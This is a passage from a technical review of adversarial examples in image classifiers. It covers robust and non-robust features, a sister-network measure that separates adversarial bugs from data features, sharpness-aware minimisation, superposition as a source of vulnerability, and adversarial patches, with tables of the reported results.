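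The other comment was Goh's leakage test, in which ten robust features alone gave 23.5% test accuracy after training on random targets. The ten features were the class scores of a robust linear classifier, so Goh could calculate their robustness exactly instead of estimating it with an attack. Because a linear classifier can use only simple patterns, 23.5% is a lower limit on the leak. This is more than a third of the 63.3% total that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Goh compares it with 88%, which is the total for Restricted ImageNet and makes the leak appear to be only about a quarter.

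### Features for one training method only

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They compared supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images, with three self-supervised methods, which need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images.

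Li and colleagues rebuilt the robust and non-robust training sets for CIFAR-10 and ran all four methods on each. They then used labels to train a linear layer on each network's representation. The table gives the accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with the original images.

| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust set | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
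| Non-robust set | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

On Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), supervised learning on the non-robust set kept 65% of its accuracy, while none of the other methods kept more than 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts of a particular training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that a classifier associates it with a label.

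The comparison with a backdoor is overstated. A planted pattern is absent from ordinary photographs, but a network trained on fixed targets classifies ordinary photographs well above chance, so the patterns it learned must occur in them. The self-supervised test is also hard to pass even if a pattern is real. An image in the non-robust set looks like a random photograph with a faint perturbation. Training without labels favors representing the photograph and does nothing to preserve the perturbation, so the representation may give the linear layer little information about the perturbation.

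The reverse experiment fits this interpretation. Li and colleagues built a non-robust set from a contrastive network, and contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy on it while supervised learning reached 18.7%. Each method seems to pick up fragile patterns that suit its own objective. (The pattern is weaker for masked images, where the set built from a masked-image network gave 22.2% with that method and 21.7% with contrastive learning.)

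Much of the disagreement is about the word "feature". If a feature is anything in an image that predicts the label on new images, non-robust features qualify. If it must also be useful to learners with other objectives, as shapes and colours are, non-robust features mostly do not qualify. The second definition matters in practice because Li and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture is the same. The separation is not absolute. In one test on CIFAR-10, an attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version lowered it to 33.2%.

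### Measuring which kind an attack has found

Nakkiran built bugs on purpose, which proved that they exist but not how often ordinary attacks produce them. Crawford and colleagues devised a way to measure this. They call an adversarial image an adversarial bug if its perturbation exploits a blind spot of one particular set of weights without adding or removing a data feature.

The measure rests on an observation about training. Networks with the same architecture and data, started from different random weights, tend to end up with very similar borders between classes. If a perturbation changes a data feature, the sister networks should react to it too. For each network under attack, Crawford and colleagues therefore trained four more in the same way and averaged their outputs. They compared the average output for the original image with the average output for the adversarial one, using the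 Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical lists of probabilities and grows as they diverge. Finally they divided by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes:

JSΔ = JS( sisters' output for x, sisters' output for x_adv ) / average JS between ordinary images of the two classes

A value near 1 means the sister networks respond as if the image had been replaced with one of the target class, and a value near 0 means they hardly respond.

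In a made-up example with two classes, suppose the sisters give a cat photograph 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and a typical dog photograph 10% "cat" and 90% "dog". If an attack changes their prediction for the cat photograph to 85% "cat" and 15% "dog", JSΔ is about 0.09. If it changes the prediction to 50% each, JSΔ is about 0.53.

To test JSΔ as a measure, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the relabelled training sets with Nakkiran's loss, which keeps JSΔ low. Networks trained on these sets reached 11.3% test accuracy for random targets and 7.8% for fixed targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for sets built with ordinary PGD. The networks therefore learned almost nothing useful from images with low JSΔ.

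The other check used the random changes from the network's training: flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and shifts in colour. A network trained this way should rely on features that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues attacked test images with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, then applied the changes at random. Ordinary PGD images kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Most of the bugs, the images built not to transfer, lost it. The share with the target label fell from 98.1% to 3.9%, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

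Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why. A bug lies at a narrow minimum of the loss for the target class, so almost any small change to the image raises that loss again. The loss around an image whose data features have changed looks about as smooth as the loss around an ordinary photograph.

The measure counts anything the sister networks share as a data feature, although they might share a weakness because of their common architecture or training method. It would also count a real pattern as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned it. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range, and warn that the approach may fail where training runs differ considerably.

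### Small budgets find bugs, larger ones find features

Crawford and colleagues used this measure to sort the successful PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. In the table, an image counts as a bug if its JSΔ is below 0.10, the loosest of their three thresholds.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: share of bugs | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: share of bugs |
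|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Nearly two thirds of the successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs at 1/255, but almost none were at 8/255. With a threshold of 0.01, however, the share at 1/255 drops to 23.1%. The share also fell as the perturbation grew for a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

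Bugs still exist at larger budgets. Nakkiran's attack used 8/255 and found a bug for nearly every image. The 0.2% describes what PGD finds when nothing steers it away from features. PGD normally keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the label changes, until its steps run out, and a larger budget lets it add more of that class's features. Some of those images may have been bugs when the label changed and gained features afterwards.

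The share of bugs is high for the adversarially trained network, but the attack succeeded much less often against it. At 5/255 the attack lowered this network's accuracy by 9 points, so bugs account for errors on roughly 4 test images in 100. At 3/255 it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 90 points, and bugs account for errors on roughly 36 in 100. Adversarial training therefore protects against bugs and also makes features harder to reverse. The attack needed a budget of about 32/255 to change most features in the adversarially trained network.

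### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If bugs sit in narrow pits, a training method that smooths the loss should remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method, though its inventors meant it to improve clean accuracy. It resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights where adversarial training perturbs the image:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

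Here v is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The training images stay as they are.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% under a small ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.13), and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. In the same comparison, adversarial training reached 57.5% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy to 64.2%.

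Zhang and colleagues believe that SAM leads a network to rely more on robust features. They argue that a layer multiplies weights by inputs, so perturbing either one perturbs the output. They also proved that SAM increases the relative weight of the strong feature in a toy task with one strong feature and many weak ones, like that of Tsipras and colleagues. But the proved increase is only a fraction of about ⅔ρ², or 0.7% when ρ is 0.1, whereas adversarial training doubles the weight when the attacker's budget is half the mean of the weak features.

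Crawford and colleagues found that with SAM, the share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. They then measured the average perturbation needed to change data features by following the gradients of the sister networks until the network under test misclassified the image. Its ℓ2 length was 0.38 for both ordinary training and SAM, and 1.61 for adversarial training. On SVHN, it was slightly lower for SAM (0.59) than for ordinary training (0.65).

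This is good evidence that SAM removes bugs and leaves the features as fragile as before. It also fits the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose budget of 0.13 is well below the length at which features start to fail in Crawford's networks. By 5/255, the SAM network's robust accuracy was 0.7%, the same as the ordinary network's.

### Why the robust training set falls short

Bugs might also explain why training on the robust set protects a network so much less than adversarial training does. In Crawford's replication, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0% with the robust set and 61.6% with adversarial training. A network could learn only robust features and still have bugs, in which case the gap would measure how much bugs contribute to its vulnerability.

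Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are only one source of the weakness, and that the model must contribute another. Using AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, they found that supervised training on a robust set gave 18.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Without random flips and crops in training, this fell to 8.2%. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 0.2% after contrastive learning on a robust set and 2.7% after masked image modelling.

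Crawford and colleagues also expected to find bugs, but found few. When they attacked the network trained on the robust set, only 9.6% of the successful images at 8/255 were bugs. The rest changed data features, at budgets that an adversarially trained network would mostly have withstood. Their explanation is that a robust feature is partly built out of many non-robust ones, so a filter that keeps the robust feature also keeps the non-robust ones, and a network trained on the filtered images can still learn to use them.

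Their figures make this the better-supported explanation of the gap, but the sister networks in this test had also trained on the robust set. Any weakness that the filtering introduced would therefore be shared by all of them and look like a data feature.

### Room for every class

Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of image space that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%, then estimated how many independent directions the samples vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with 10 to 20, depending on the method, for real photographs of a class. They argue that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those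 with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, and their regions lay further from ordinary images.

The search starts from noise that already varies in all directions, so part of the estimate reflects the starting points. The toy calculation is also only a partial explanation. It replaces a class region with a random ellipsoid, whose expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises from very low to full. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows.

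Still, the geometry helps explain why bugs are so easy to find. Salvatore and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP, a network that matches images with written captions, using both real descriptions and a string of random letters. The regions for both were equally large, with more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. No photograph has features of a meaningless string, so most of the region for such a string can have little to do with features of the data. This does not conflict with the fixed-target experiment, which concerns the particular route PGD takes into a region.

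### What each kind gives an attacker

For an attacker without access to the target's weights, adversarial images that exploit features of the data are far more useful than those that don't. In Nakkiran's tests, PGD images made a newly trained network predict the intended class 52% to 82% of the time, so the attacker can build them on their own network. They also still work after the cropping and colour changes that an image may undergo before it reaches a classifier. But they need a larger perturbation, which averaged 0.013 per pixel on Crawford's ordinary network (about 3 of 255 brightness steps) and 0.051 on the adversarially trained one (about 13).

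Attackers can also exploit features by altering the training data. Nakkiran pointed out that an attacker can make a classifier wrong in a chosen way by imperceptibly altering every training image while leaving the labels correct. If each cat image carries a faint "deer" pattern and the label "cat", the network learns that the pattern means "cat" and labels real deer as cats. Based on figures from Ilyas and colleagues, changing each training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm would be enough to make the classifier mislabel 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images in this way.

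An attack that exploits a bug in one network usually requires white-box access, and a random crop or a comparison with a retrained network will often expose it. But it needs less change to the image than an attack that exploits features of the data, which matters when the perturbation budget is very small. It also usually fools only the targeted network. An investigator who retrained the same architecture on the same data and tested the image on the copy would nearly always get the correct label, and might conclude that nothing was wrong with the image.

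## How does the way a network stores features determine which perturbations work?

A classifier's representation often has to store more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Changing one feature then also changes the measured values of others, and an attacker can exploit these side effects. This explanation attributes the weakness to how the network stores features, whereas Ilyas and colleagues traced much of it to patterns in the data.

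### Superposition and interference

In a simple model of a layer, each feature i has a feature direction vᵢ, a list of numbers as long as the representation. A feature present with strength aᵢ adds aᵢ times its direction to the representation h. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h and vⱼ: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If every direction has length 1, the result is

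vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The first term is the strength of feature j itself, and the sum is interference from the other features. The dot product of two directions is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than m features must let some of them overlap. This is called superposition, and it is hard to avoid in the last layer of a large classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers.

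Overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because each image contains only a few of the features. Suppose 200 other features overlap with feature j by 0.05 each, half of them positively and half negatively, and an ordinary image contains five of them at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 0.11 in the reading of feature j. The network can remove an error of that size by subtracting a constant, say 0.2, from every reading and replacing negative results with zero.

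An attacker who can change each feature by only 0.05 can change all 200 at once, each in the direction that raises the reading of feature j. The contributions add up to 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5, well above the constant, so the network registers a feature that the image does not contain. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted sum of pixels, except that here the many small weights result from the way the network stores features.

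Elhage and colleagues first demonstrated such an attack in 2022 on a toy model, a small network that compresses a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), Elhage's team calculated the perturbations directly instead of searching by gradient, and limited their length to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

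### The best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task to work out which perturbation does the most damage in a compressed classifier. Each input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses x into m numbers, h = Wx, and uses them to compute scores for k classes, where k is larger than m.

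The researchers could recompute the correct class after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. With photographs, researchers have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct class unchanged.

The score of class c is w_c · h, where w_c is the list of weights for that class. A perturbation δ moves the representation by Wδ, so the target class gains on the source class by

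(w_target − w_source) · Wδ = δ · Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_target − w_source) gives the largest dot product. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

where ∝ means "proportional to". For a single input number i, the change is proportional to vᵢ · (w_target − w_source), where vᵢ is the direction along which the network stores that number. The attacker changes every input whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, even if that input is evidence for neither of them.

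### Four classes in two dimensions

A model with four classes and one input number per class is small enough to check by hand. It stores class 1 along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1), class 3 along (−1, 0) and class 4 along (0, −1), and uses the same directions to compute the scores. Classes 1 and 3 are opposite each other, as are classes 2 and 4, and the two pairs are at right angles. The model reduces an input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) to x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, which are the scores of classes 1 and 2. Classes 3 and 4 get the same two numbers with the opposite sign.

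For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference w_target − w_source is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, +1, +1 and −1, so the best perturbation is a multiple of (−1, +1, +1, −1). The table shows the result of adding 0.08 times this vector to the input (1.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1).

| Class | Original entry | Perturbed entry | Original score in the compressed model | Perturbed score in the compressed model |
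|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.90 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.60 | −0.76 |

Class 1 still has the largest entry, so it is the correct answer, but the compressed model scores class 2 at 0.76 and class 1 at 0.74, so it predicts class 2. A model with four dimensions can give each class its own direction at right angles to the others. Its scores then equal the entries, so it still predicts class 1.

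Adding s times the perturbation narrows the gap between the first two entries by 2s. It narrows the gap between their scores in the compressed model by 4s, because the changes to x₃ and x₄ also affect those scores. Both gaps start at 0.3, so the compressed model switches to class 2 at s = 0.075 and is wrong until s = 0.15, when the correct answer also changes.

If x₃ and x₄ are both zero, the compressed model's scores for classes 1 and 2 are exactly right. Compression therefore causes little error on sparse data, where x₃ and x₄ are usually zero, but an attacker can cause errors by choosing inputs that make them nonzero.

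### Does PGD find the same perturbation?

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on their trained networks and compared its perturbations with the formula's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random perturbations scored 0.00. A version of the network with a non-linear output gave nearly the same figures. In a separate test with 90 classes, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model scored 0.79, and one that uses no gradients scored 0.55.

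This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. As Shi and colleagues point out, the formula alone does not make superposition the source of the weakness. The formula holds for any network that computes its scores as weighted sums, compressed or not, and following such a network's gradient should give roughly the same perturbation. Superposition adds the change to inputs of unrelated classes, like x₃ and x₄ above, which would be zero if all directions were at right angles.

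Stevinson and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the amount of compression. When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They also varied the number of classes per dimension in networks of two widths and measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

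| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily as more classes share each dimension. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole pattern: 10 classes in 5 dimensions gave 87.2%, while only 6 classes in 2 dimensions gave 31.0%. (The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% even though no attack succeeded in the other test. The two results agree if the remaining errors come from perturbations that also changed the correct class.)

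Another experiment forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

### The arrangement matters as well as the number

Two equally compressed networks can have different weak points. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where class 1 lies along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the input for class 3. If class 3 instead lies along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, the best attack lowers the input for class 3 by 1.41 for every unit it changes the inputs for classes 1 and 2.

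Rotating or reflecting all the feature directions together doesn't change which perturbations work best, because it preserves every dot product between the directions. An attack built on one network should therefore work on another whose directions differ only in this way. Independently trained networks could share weak points without sharing weights, as long as something pushes them towards the same arrangement of directions.

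In the artificial task, the data determined how the networks arranged their features. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with different random starting weights on three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, each class's input tended to be active together with that of one partner class. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and the inputs of neighbouring classes were often active together.

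The more structure the data had, the more similarly the networks arranged their features. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' arrangements was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 33% to 98%. Photographs contain many correlated features, so this similarity plausibly contributes to transfer between ordinary classifiers, although the experiment does not show how much.

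### Vision transformers

An image classifier has many non-linear layers between the pixels and the class scores, so the formula no longer gives the exact best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues tested the weaker claim that the overlaps between class directions in the last layer predict which other classes' scores an attack changes.

One study trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck, an extra narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, it used gradients to estimate how the pixel perturbation affected each class's score. It also calculated how much each class's direction overlapped with w_target − w_source, which depends only on the weights of the last layer. It then measured the correlation between these two quantities across classes, leaving out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. One attack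 that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

The table shows how the results changed with the width of the bottleneck. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
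| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell as the overlap shrank, as the theory predicts. It fell less on CIFAR-100, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Some of the effect is built in, however, because with only two dimensions, two numbers determine how all ten scores change. Any attack that moves roughly from source to target must then affect the other classes in much the predicted way.

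The narrowest transformers were also poor classifiers, but this does not seem to explain the trend. In a ResNet-50 with the same bottlenecks, clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

Robust accuracy stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width, even though the average overlap in the last layer fell to a fifth of its highest value, which is a problem for the theory. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that attacks do not simply exploit a lack of capacity, because accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images rose while robust accuracy did not. In these classifiers, the overlap between class directions helps predict what an attack does to the scores, but not whether it will succeed. The attack may also use overlapping features in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure.

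A network can also compress its representation without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, in a transformer with 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the representation's variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Does training for robustness reduce superposition?

If overlap causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between overlap and vulnerability in both directions, using a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They measured superposition as features per dimension, which they could calculate from the weights.

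To vary the amount of superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data that differed in how often features appeared. When features were rarer, the models stored more of them. Models that stored more features were more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack whose perturbation was a tenth as long as the average input. Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, which confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarity by itself should make a model harder to attack. If so, this bias would hide the effect rather than create it.

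At the same feature frequency, models trained on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs stored fewer features and were less vulnerable than models trained without adversarial inputs. In the models compared directly, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

Vulnerability seems to depend on how a model arranges its feature directions as well as on how many features it stores. It dipped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. An opposite pair is relatively safe because each feature receives interference from only one other, and that interference is negative, so a model that replaces negative readings with zero discards it.

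The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They applied these to ResNet-18 classifiers trained for ImageNet at four levels of ℓ2 robustness. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

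Shi and colleagues say they know of no other explanation for this. But adversarial training discards information about the image, which could also explain it, because simpler activations should be easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. They also warn that untested factors limit what this measure can show about the number of features or their interference.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active for ordinary and adversarial images. In the last of the four stages, PGD images activated 351 on average, images made with the one-step fast gradient sign method 128, and unmodified images 126. Attacks that exploit many overlapping features at once should activate more of them, so the PGD result fits the theory, and the one-step attack may be too weak to show the effect. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs might also activate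 many extra directions for any sufficiently unusual input.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different answer using a different measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" from each direction's share of the total activation. Four equally active directions count as four effective features, but if one accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, the count is about 1.2.

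Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could either raise or lower the number of features a network represents. The number fell by up to 60% on problems with ten classes and up to doubled on problems with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late ones. They conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while a network short of capacity drops some.

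The two ResNet-18 results could both be right, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and leaves a network much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 networks became more robust while their number of effective features increased, which contradicts the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's real features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons.

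### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the toy models to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but decided in advance which features were robust. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones.

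The adversarially trained model dropped the seventy weak features and kept the thirty strong ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. A normally trained model dropped no features at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards the non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

The match is exact, but the set-up almost guarantees it. The attack's length was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 here, while a weak feature's value never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can overwrite any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature adds at most 0.04 to the model's squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. The model also only has to reconstruct a list of numbers, with no classes, so the weak features don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which requires them to predict a label.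 Elimadi describes the set-up as an approximation and proposes testing the idea on real networks.

If Elimadi's explanation holds more widely, it weakens the argument of Gorton and Lewis. They treat the drop in superposition after adversarial training as evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable. In Elimadi's account, superposition drops because the network discards features that were fragile for other reasons, and the remaining features need less room.

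### Overlapping storage or fragile data?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget, and that any network relying on a fragile feature is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how the network represents the feature. In their account, the same feature is robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that separate the classes, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

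The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues shows that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The task contains no fragile patterns, since the label is the class with the most evidence, and attacks succeed only when the network has too few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that superposition is necessary, and the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows that it is not. In that task, each weak feature has its own input and the classifier compresses nothing, but a small perturbation still fools it.

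The two explanations also overlap in what they predict, because a perturbation that exploits interference can still contain real evidence for the target class. In the four-class model, attacks on class 2 from the other three classes are proportional to (−1, +1, +1, −1), (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (0, +2, 0, −2). On average they raise x₂ and lower x₄, while the changes to x₁ and x₃ cancel. A new network trained on the perturbed inputs with the label "class 2" would correctly learn that a high x₂ means class 2.

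Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images for a similar reason, because the perturbations combine interfering but useful features. They did not test this. The fixed-target version of the experiment is harder to explain this way, because every attack on a given target starts from the same class and the misleading changes do not cancel.

Interference also blurs the distinction between adversarial bugs and features of the data. When Stevinson and colleagues used independent inputs, attacks rarely transferred between networks, so they looked like bugs in a single network. With the ring-shaped data, almost all attacks transferred, so the sister-network test of Crawford and colleagues would count them as changes to data features. Yet the networks had the same kind of weakness in both cases. Attacks transferred with the ring-shaped data because it determined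 how the networks arranged their features, so they shared the same arrangement.

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about network width. If overlap between features is the main cause of vulnerability, a wider network trained on the same data should be more robust. If the main cause is fragile patterns in the data, extra width should not help much unless the training method also changes. The vision transformer results favour the second prediction, at least for the last layer. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether superposition is necessary for vulnerability in deep networks generally, and how common the mechanism is in those networks.

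### Neurons with one main job

Much of the case for widespread superposition came from neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, which researchers took as a sign that networks pack several features together. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an October 2026 essay. Its central claim, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, is that the cause in early examples "wasn't superposition, but several ordinary, mostly fixable issues".

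One of the best-known examples was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The essay also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that this definition of a single meaning is too loose.

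Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those that sparse autoencoders find. They used this finding to build a method that traces a model's internal circuits with gradients.

These findings weaken an already inconclusive argument for superposition. Shi and colleagues note that a network can store its features at right angles and still have neurons that respond to several of them, if the feature directions do not line up with individual neurons. The findings do not affect the toy-model results or the measured overlaps between class directions, because neither relies on interpreting neurons.

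Neurons that each have a single job can still interfere with one another. The vision transformer of Stevinson and colleagues has 1,536 such neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 18,432 in total, and they all add their output to a shared list of 384 numbers. The directions they write along must therefore overlap, whatever each neuron means. An attacker's gain depends on how large those overlaps are and how many of them a small change to the pixels can exploit at once, which a count of single-purpose neurons does not measure.

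## How can an image generator find visible features that fool a classifier?

An image generator lets an attacker search among recognisable features, such as stripes, coloured balls or a bird's plumage, instead of individual pixel values. A faint perturbation that makes a classifier label a bee as a fly shows that the classifier can fail, but it usually looks like noise. It therefore gives people little idea of which ordinary photographs of bees the classifier will also get wrong.

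Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for adversarial images that avoid this problem. They wanted the feature that causes the error to be one a person can describe, and to work on many images and in many conditions, since a description drawn from one image may not hold for the next. Some animals use such features. The ringlet butterfly has eyespots on its wings that startle predators against many backgrounds. The mimic octopus copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of one as a sea snake.

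### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that a change be hard to see. Their attacker replaces one part of the image outright, with any pixel values at all, and leaves the rest alone. They write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x after someone has rotated or resized the patch p by a transformation t and pasted it in at location l. The best patch for a target class ŷ is then

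p̂ = the patch p that maximises the average over x, l, t of log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) )

Gradient steps on the patch's pixels raise this average. Because the average covers many photographs, patch positions and sizes, the patch can't depend on any particular background. This makes it a universal attack, like the perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that theirs changed every pixel.

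Brown and colleagues printed such a patch as a sticker and put it on a table next to a banana. The sticker changed the VGG16 network's label for the scene from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues explain that an ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster pasted in at the same size worked far less well.

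Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 random images. A patch trained on four networks and tested on a fifth had to be considerably larger than one built with white-box access. On a phone app they had not trained against, the patch sometimes worked, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The patch remained largely effective when they forced it to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign.

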